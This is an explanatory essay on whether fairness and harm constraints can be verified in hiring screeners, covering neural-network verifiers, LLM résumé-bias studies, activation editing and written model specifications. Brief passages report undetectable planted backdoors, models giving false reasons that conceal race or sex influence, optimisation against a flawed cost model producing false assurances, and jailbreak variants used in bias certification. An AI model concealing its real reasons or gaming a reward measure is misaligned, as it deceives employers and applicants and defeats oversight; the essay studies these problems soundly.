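NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that any particular screener is hard to verify, or even that most networks built from puzzles are. The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, includes 100 such networks, made from random puzzles with 2 to 100 variables. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 problems within the time limit. Random puzzles may well be easier than the worst ones of the same size.

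How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights express the function. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so that the unit is always active and just passes z on. The expression

max(0, z − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − z) + 0.5

also equals z, but it contains two units that switch on and off, so the verifier has more cases to consider. Developers therefore have some control over how easily others can check their screener. Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that a developer can plant behaviour in some models that no efficient procedure can find.

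### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, sets a stronger limit for computer programs in general. No checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can determine, for every screening program, whether it ever interviews an applicant without a nursing licence. Suppose one could. Take any program Q, and write a screener that runs Q to the end and then interviews everybody. The screener interviews unlicensed applicants if Q finishes, and interviews no one if Q never finishes. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in general.

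The argument doesn't work for an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons and then stops, so it can't run Q. For a ReLU network and a rule made of linear inequalities, the case-splitting described in the previous section always reaches an answer eventually. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program.

### Sound, complete and fast

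Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

- soundness: it never certifies a model that breaks the rule;
- completeness: it certifies every model that obeys the rule;
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Agarwal asks whether AI systems in general behave as intended, but the argument would apply equally to a hiring screener. The first half of the argument shows that a sound and complete verification procedure can't be tractable. For ReLU networks this follows from NP-completeness, and for systems that can carry out any computation it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with a limited input length and finite precision are not in the second group.

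The second half is supposed to show, independently, that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. A fast procedure can run a model on only finitely many inputs, and another model might give the same outputs on all of them but differ elsewhere. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 if its input x, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ. The rule is that it must output 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 satisfies the rule and one with θ = 0.06 breaks it, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests only other inputs can't distinguish the two, so it must either certify the classifier that breaks the rule or reject the one that satisfies it.

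This assumes that the verifier learns about the model only by running it. But in Agarwal's definition the verifier receives the model, so a program that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 always gives the right answer in one step. Even a verifier that can't see θ could run the classifier at x = 0.05 and certify it if the output is 1. It would be wrong only when θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that a verifier with n queries must wrongly reject a range of classifiers at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but that proof sets the rule's cut-off after the verifier has chosen its queries.

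If P equalled NP, a verifier that reads a ReLU network's weights could quickly decide, without error, whether the network satisfies any given linear rule. Agarwal, however, claims that the second limit would remain even then.

The trilemma still holds, because the first half is enough to prove it. Provided that P ≠ NP, no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable for ReLU networks in general, but this limit doesn't apply to every simpler kind of model. The second half still matters for someone who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs.

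Agarwal's experiment used a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, and the rule that the output must be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds proved the rule for boxes covering up to 49% of this region, but failed for boxes covering 64% or more. Each hidden unit's crease is a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. A complete verifier could check those pieces one by one, so the failure reflects loose bounds, as in the example in the previous section, and doesn't support the stronger claim.

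### What verifiers can do now

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks, rules and time limits. Its main track had 24 sets of problems in 2026, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), proving the rule in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

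Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning the agent wrote the program at their direction.

The largest network had 138 million parameters, whereas the fairness verifiers in the previous section worked on networks with at most a few hundred neurons. These results are hard to compare, though, because the rules cover very different sets of inputs.

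| Problem set | What each rule covers | Largest network, parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Changes to the pixels of one photograph | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| SafeNLP | A small region around one sentence and its rewordings | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | A range of positions and speeds of two aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | Every state of a control system | 4,000 | 12 of 12 |

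About two-thirds of the 3,373 problems concern small changes around one input. Under a typical rule, the network must keep giving the same answer when the pixels in one picture each become slightly lighter or darker. The equivalent for a hiring screener would be a proof that one applicant's result stays the same if their experience changes by a month or their test score by a point. That proof wouldn't cover other applicants, or a change of sex, which moves an input all the way from 0 to 1.

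Small input regions are easier to verify because most units stay either active or inactive throughout the region. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on a 300-unit network for aircraft collision avoidance. For one of the five inputs they tried, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 altered the network's advice, 22 minutes for changes of up to 0.05, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. They also proved a similar rule for all inputs at once by joining two copies of a network, but only for small networks.

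Verifiers have become much faster. Some of the original checks on the collision-avoidance networks took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check.

Cersyve is the closest match to a rule about all possible applicants, because each of its networks must satisfy two conditions everywhere in a bounded space of states. Three tools solved all 12 problems, but the networks have at most six inputs. A screener with a few dozen features could be just as small and still be harder to verify, because it has more inputs and because checking attribute invariance requires two copies of the network.

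The 94% success rate also depends on which problems the competition includes. For some sets, the proposers left out cases that an older method could already prove. None of the sets concerns hiring or a protected attribute.

### Rules about several runs

The competition was the first to use VNN-LIB 2.0, a language that can express rules about two runs of a network. Every set in the main track was also available in this language. The extended track included 50 problems about whether a collision-avoidance network is monotone, a property that compares two runs. All 50 had counterexamples, and four tools found every one. In another 50 problems involving related collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN proved 46 and found counterexamples to the other four.

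The tools can therefore take properties like attribute invariance as input and check them. These networks have only 300 units and five inputs, so it is still unclear how far such checks can scale.

### Networks trained to be easy to verify

Certified training, which penalises the worst case within a region, should make proofs easier to find. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image to determine whether small changes to the pixels could change the classification. It ran out of time in 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, about 5%. These timeouts used about 35 days of computing.

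When a verifier leaves some checks unanswered, it can be impossible to tell which of two networks is better. The table compares two networks trained on the same images, with the same limit on how much each pixel may change. An image counts towards certified accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the classification.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
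|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network could be more robust than the standard one, even though it looks less robust. If every unanswered check would have succeeded with more time, the true figures would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the standard one.

Kaulen chose 60 of the checks for the competition, including 18 that had run out of time. The best tool solved 38 of the 60.

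### Proofs about the wrong arithmetic

Most verifiers ignore rounding. Manino and colleagues show why this matters with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of max(0, x):

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

A proof that a function never decreases in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that computes it, because the program rounds. SoftSign, for example, never falls as its input x rises in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.0000029 gives 0.93749994. If x were years of experience, an applicant with a minute and a half more experience would get a slightly lower score.

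Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations, because (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The same network can therefore give different outputs on different hardware. Manino and colleagues note that these differences are large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs. If developers can bound the rounding error, they can prove a slightly stricter rule that leaves room for it.

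The competition had to change its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that missed the conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule, another could refute it, and both could be scored as correct. Since 2026, the counterexample's input has had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If that output misses the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that proved the rule.

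A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. VNN-LIB 2.0 also helps by requiring each query to specify the type of number it is about.

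### Wrong verdicts

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The VNN-COMP competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. It also counts a reported violation as an error if the tool doesn't provide a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Problems solved | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
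| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed. The table includes only the errors that the organisers could detect. If a tool wrongly reports that a rule holds, they usually notice only when another tool finds a counterexample.

One set of competition problems used 200 pictures and two small vision transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify than a plain ReLU network. A tool called ACT reported that the rule held in all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT got full marks, although it made ten errors on other problems. Ladner and colleagues note that the set may fail to reveal unsound verifiers because its proposers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples. ACT may be right about the 77 cases that α,β-CROWN did not prove, but the competition provides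 no way to tell.

Some sets exist to catch such errors. The logical puzzles have known answers, and another set contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, where α,β-CROWN made its only error. The competition also admits SobolBox, a tool that reports a rule as proved when an extensive search finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound.

### Proofs that another program can check

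Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. A verifier could also write out its proofs so that a separate, much simpler program can check them. In the previous section's example, the proof that sex never changes a score by more than 0.52 divides the test results into three ranges and gives a bound for each. The checker only has to confirm that the ranges cover everything from 0 to 1 and that each bound follows from the weights. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the ranges, so a bug in the search can't lead to a false certificate. This would be especially useful for a verifier such as Vibecheck, whose code came largely from an AI agent.

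Katz and colleagues listed checkable proofs as future work in 2017, and researchers have since built verifiers that produce them. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring them in the competition is still a longer-term goal. Proofs for hard problems can also be very long, because a branch-and-bound search may split the inputs into millions of parts and the proof has to cover each one.

A checker also needs an exact definition of what the verifier claims to have proved. The first version of VNN-LIB had none, which Roy and colleagues call an obstacle to proof certificates. They define the new version mathematically and have used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to check that the definition is consistent. But a query also refers to a network file, usually in a format called ONNX, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group began writing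 one in 2024 for part of the format and had announced no release date by May 2026. Until there is one, a fully checked proof still relies on an assumption about what the network file means.

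## Can a constraint be enforced on a language model that screens applicants?

The verifiers described so far need a list of features, a range for each feature and a network small enough to search. Many employers now give résumés to a general-purpose language model, which takes plain text and returns a score, a summary or a "yes".

A language model reads a résumé as text, so there is no column to delete. An employer can remove the applicant's name, but the models in the Singapore study of anonymised résumés still inferred ethnicity and gender from languages and hobbies. The set of possible inputs also has no simple description. If a model's vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁴⁹ different texts of 500 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and nobody has a formula that picks out the résumés. The rule is usually an instruction in the prompt, such as "do not consider race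 or sex", and nothing in the model's design forces its output to comply.

### What counts as changing only the attribute

An auditor can check attribute invariance on a form with a box for sex just by changing the entry, but in free text someone has to decide which words indicate the attribute.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name and title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive words, such as "understanding" for a woman and "technical" for a man. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations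 of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

Whether this breaks attribute invariance depends partly on whether descriptive words such as "technical" count as part of an applicant's sex. Keita and colleagues tested four models on 300 résumés, varying the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. An employer who thinks a model should be allowed to respond to the descriptive words would therefore record a smaller violation, and in some cases none.

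A developer could try to avoid this choice by requiring that the same qualifications always lead to the same result. Small open models are far from meeting that rule. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates in five forms each, including bullet points, prose and a more polished version, keeping the evidence of competence the same. Six models scored every résumé, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same job. Changing the form of both résumés in a pair changed the outcome of the comparison in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model.

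### Which groups the models favour

Name-swap experiments give a model the same application under different names. They copy field experiments in which economists send matched applications to employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job postings. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and the model had to decide yes or no on a phone interview.

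GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results were no longer significant after correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then improved. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

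Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, also found that newer models favoured Black and female candidates. They had nine models choose between equally qualified candidates. The models chose White men least often, although GPT-5's choices were nearly even. For a sales job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed.

Other studies found the opposite, and differences in design explain at least some of the disagreement. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred White-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests. That study used embedding models, which rank résumés by how closely the text resembles the job description instead of answering questions as a chatbot does. Keita and colleagues' models favoured men, but they estimated salaries instead of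 choosing whom to interview, and they were given descriptive words as well as names. A model asked for a salary estimate may also predict what people actually earn, which would reproduce existing pay gaps.

An average gap understates how often a name changes the result, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The table shows three of Gao and colleagues' models.

| Model | Names favoured on average | Pairs with different decisions |
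|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, by 2.12 points | 1,396 (5.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black, by 3.01 points | 3,643 (15.2%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, by 0.67 points | 547 (2.3%) |

Gemma's count was the lowest of all 14 models, so every model gave different answers to at least 2.3% of pairs, including the four with no significant gap between the races. Gao and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, but identical requests can still produce slightly different results, so a few of these changes may have nothing to do with the names.

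### Bias, noise and competence

Random variation is a much bigger problem when the model runs with its normal settings. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 résumés from 11 occupations. The models rated each résumé on seven criteria, and a formula turned the ratings into a score out of 100. Adding a name, or stating the applicant's sex, ethnicity or origin, had no statistically significant effect on average scores or ranks.

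Running the same résumés again changed who made the shortlist. Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the scores from seven runs to find the top five applicants in each pool. On average, a single run of GPT-6 Luna left out 30% of those applicants, and a single run of GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%. Adding demographic information removed about as many people from the shortlists as a rerun did for GPT-6 Luna, and fewer for GPT-6.1 Sol. This much noise could mask a small bias. JEV, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, varied far less between runs. With JEV, the same test detected demographic effects, though none was larger than 0.37 points out of 100.

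A name can also affect individuals without putting any group at a consistent disadvantage. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, changing only the name on each résumé. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The facts stayed largely the same, and the average positivity of the wording differed between groups by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the assessments sometimes varied with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When a language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions became less stable, but no group was consistently harmed. An audit that compares selection rates could miss this. A recruiter would probably miss it too, because 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name and none contained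 the surname.

Some screeners look fair only because they score strong and weak applicants alike. Webster audited eight AI platforms and found that several of those with little apparent bias failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A model that gives every applicant the same score satisfies both attribute invariance and demographic parity, so a fairness test needs to be paired with a test of whether the model picks the better applicant.

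Castleman and colleagues built such a test by generating pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and between one and three more. With a difference of one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 87% of the pairs written by one model and 93% of those written by another. GPT-5 did so in 83% and 90%, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% and 50%, mostly because it declined to choose. When the candidates were equally qualified, declining was the right answer, but most models declined less than 90% of the time once the résumés contained demographic cues.

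### Instructions against bias

The easiest way to impose a rule on a language model is to state it in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. They used real résumés from information technology, varied the candidate's apparent race and sex, and asked models whether to offer an interview. When the prompt was otherwise simple, the instructions kept the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates to about 2 percentage points or less.

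Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include. Adding a description of Meta's culture from its public careers page widened Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when these three had to give reasons before answering, but came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all experiments, average gaps reached 12 points, and every significant one favoured Black or female candidates.

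Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged this, but the gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases. The cause is still unclear, and an employer can't assume that an instruction that passed a test will keep working after somebody edits the rest of the prompt.

### Redaction

Karvonen and Marks also tried anonymous résumés that differed only in a line about an alumni network. Some named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges may also differ in perceived prestige and region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. However, editing the models' internal representation of race reduced the gap.

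In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared nine language models with Eightfold's product on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and the language models' prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to judge candidates on protected attributes. When the four-fifths rule was applied to racial groups, the models' ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and only one model passed. Eightfold's product had a ratio of 0.96.

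These ratios show that redaction and an instruction together don't ensure similar selection rates. They don't measure how strongly the models responded to race, because real applicants also differ in their qualifications. The comparison with Eightfold's own product needs independent confirmation.

### Editing the model's activations

When a language model processes a résumé, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Developers with access to these numbers can change them before the model answers.

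Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, which they scale to length 1. They then replace each activation list v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 1 and 3, b is 2, and the edit moves a token at 2.7 and a token at 1.2 to 2. Karvonen and Marks subtract a similar term for sex, and they apply the edit to every token in every layer.

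They tested the edit on four open models, in the settings where instructions had failed. The gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that revealed race only through a college, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented texts that indicated race and sex explicitly or through names. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others.

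On this evidence, editing activations is much more reliable than an instruction, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the constraint. Information about race or sex can survive the edit, as it can with the linear erasure methods described earlier. The 2.5-point figure was measured on particular résumés and prompts. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit its activations.

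### Whether the stated reasons reveal the bias

A recruiter may not be able to spot a biased decision by reading the model's explanation. Karvonen and Marks collected explanations from three commercial models in settings where the decisions showed a clear gap between groups. Using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, they found no explanation that mentioned race or sex.

They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write out its reasoning at length before it answers. In one setting, its interview rates for Black and female candidates were 10 to 11 points higher. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the reasoning never mentioned either. Castleman and colleagues saw something similar in models' justifications. In some, the model acknowledged that two candidates were equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting", although the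 résumés had similar formats. An employer therefore has to compare decisions on matched résumés, because each explanation can look reasonable by itself.

### Statistical certificates for prompts

Matched résumés can also support a statistical certificate. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called LLMCert-B. The user chooses a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and a distribution of texts to put in front of them. The texts can be random tokens or variations on known jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. The program draws a text, runs the model on every version of the prompt with that text in front, and checks whether the responses show bias. After many draws, it calculates a confidence interval for the probability that the responses are unbiased.

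An auditor could test a hiring screener by drawing past résumés at random, giving each one two names from a list, and counting how often the decision changes. Suppose 1,000 pairs produce no change. If the true rate of changes is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that changing the name alters at most 0.3% of decisions.

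Such a certificate applies only to the prompts, résumés and names that the auditor could have drawn. An auditor using Karvonen and Marks's simple prompt could have correctly certified a small gap for Mistral Small 24B, but the gap would have been 11 points once the employer added a company description. A test that changes only names also doesn't measure the effects of colleges, hobbies or descriptive words. If the screener's answers vary from run to run, the auditor also needs to run identical résumés twice, as Nghiem and colleagues did, to find out how many of the changes the names caused.

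### Proofs about small transformers

A proof about every possible input would not depend on a distribution. Language models, however, are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention determines how much each token draws on the others. The bounds that work for small ReLU networks become very loose after many layers of attention.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten the proofs by first working out how a model does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they trained one-layer transformers to read a few numbers and return the largest. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million.

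The trained models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can use this by calculating how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one and how far the copying can go wrong, then combining the worst cases into a lower bound on accuracy. This takes far fewer calculations than running every input, but the bound is lower than the true accuracy because the worst cases may never occur together. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building a proof on 151 trained models. A more faithful account of how the model works gave a tighter bound. The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern, because a short proof has to assume they all add up in the worst direction.

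In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took a third of the time needed to run every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

Unlike these tasks, résumé screening has no complete list of inputs and no known right answer for each. Even a small language model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and eight billion parameters. A proof of attribute invariance wouldn't require knowing who deserves an interview, but it would require a definition of which texts count as the same résumé with the applicant's sex changed.

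### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Many employers have a person make the final decision, which could compensate for a model that doesn't reliably obey a constraint. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the five candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Participants saw either no AI recommendations or simulated ones with a set level of racial bias.

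For high-status jobs, participants chose a White majority 49% of the time without recommendations, and 75% of the time when the AI was moderately biased, favouring White candidates 74% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to some extent. Hiring experience made no significant difference, though probably few participants were professional recruiters.

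Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. In both experiments, changing the recommendations affected the outcome more than having a person review them.

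Field data from Denmark are more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters saw a list of AI-recommended candidates, which they could use or ignore before searching the database themselves. Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by comparing how often the process selected qualified men and qualified women. Recruiters who searched without the AI produced more balanced lists than the AI alone, and those who looked at its recommendations before searching produced the most balanced lists.

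The Danish recruiters had more opportunity to depart from the AI's advice than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. They viewed about 106 CVs per job on average and could add anyone they found. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four minutes to choose among four similar candidates, with little except the recommendation to separate them. The Danish portal also hid names, photographs and gender from recruiters. But the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so searches with AI may have differed from those without it in other ways that affected the balance between men and women.

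## Can broader values, such as avoiding harm, be specified and verified?

The rules so far concern the decisions a screener makes. A rule such as "do no harm" concerns what happens to people afterwards.

Suppose five employers in a town each reject 30% of qualified nurses. If they use different screeners whose mistakes are independent, a qualified nurse who applies to all five has a chance of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of getting no interview. If all five use the same screener and she sends the same application, the chance is 30%. The shared screener may be one of the original five, so we can't tell how much harm it does just by examining the function it computes.

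Checking such a rule therefore takes a world model, W, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. One possible limit on harm is

P_W(harm | x, f(x)) − P_W(harm | x, baseline) ≤ δ, for every applicant x in the stated set

Here f(x) is the screener's decision, "harm" might mean a year without work, and δ is the largest increase in risk the rule allows. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives an example of a similar limit that uses doing nothing as the baseline.

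The right baseline for a screener isn't obvious. If recruiters used to reject 40% of qualified nurses, a screener that rejects 30% reduces harm compared with the recruiters but increases it compared with interviewing everyone. With 100 applicants and only 20 interviews, no screener can meet a limit of δ = 0 against the baseline of interviewing everyone, because 80 people have to miss out.

A rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful seems not to need a world model, but verifying it would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult.

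### Learning what counts as harm

Developers can also try to learn a measure of harm from people's judgments. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. In Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. This produces a reward model R and a cost model C, which is positive for answers it classes as harmful. The aim is to

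maximise the average of R(x, y) subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and answer y

There are far too many possible answers to enforce this directly, so training uses a weaker constraint, which requires the average of C(x, y) to be at most −d, where d is a safety margin. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to meet this constraint.

When a limit applies to the average harm score, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 99 answers score −1 and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, so the model passes even if the average must be −0.4 or lower. Peng and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 and proposed penalising violations on each prompt separately.

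Even a constraint on every prompt depends on the accuracy of the cost model. Suppose a chatbot advises rejected applicants, and the people who judged its training examples couldn't check the facts. The cost model ranks 99% of answers correctly but gives the lowest cost to the other 1%, which falsely assure applicants that nothing in their application needs to change. A randomly chosen answer has a 1% chance of being one of these. But if the chatbot generates 100 answers and sends the one with the lowest cost, the chance of sending a false assurance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 answers, it is 99%. Training against the cost model can have the same effect, because it also favors answers with a low cost.

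This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable when it is used as a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the better a system is at optimising, the more accurate its specification may need to be. Collecting more judgments doesn't necessarily help, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several reward functions.

### Written specifications

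Some developers describe the behaviour they want in a document written in ordinary language and train models to follow it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

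According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of actions. The boundaries work as constraints, but foreseeing consequences requires a world model. The only one here is whatever the language model has learned, and nobody has written that down or checked it.

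OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even if some people dislike the result in a particular case. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, and OpenAI does not want its models to decide for themselves what is good for the world. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 relies mostly on judgment and explanation, with a short list of absolute prohibitions.

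In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' documents. They used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, kept 20 for each statement in a document, and had a model judge its own answers.

| Developer | Statements in the document | Answers judged compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 64% |

These models are now old, and the figures don't measure how often the models broke the rules in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues selected prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. The judge's errors also matter more as models improve. Suppose a model complies 99% of the time, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of compliant answers and passes 20% of violations. The measured compliance rate is then about 94%, and most of the apparent violations are the judge's mistakes.

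Some low scores came from the wording of the Model Spec. One statement required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked them as non-compliant, so a model could have raised its score by giving less useful help.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues searched for such conflicts more systematically. They tested twelve leading models on generated scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles. The models' behaviour differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and strong disagreement often indicated a problem in the specification.

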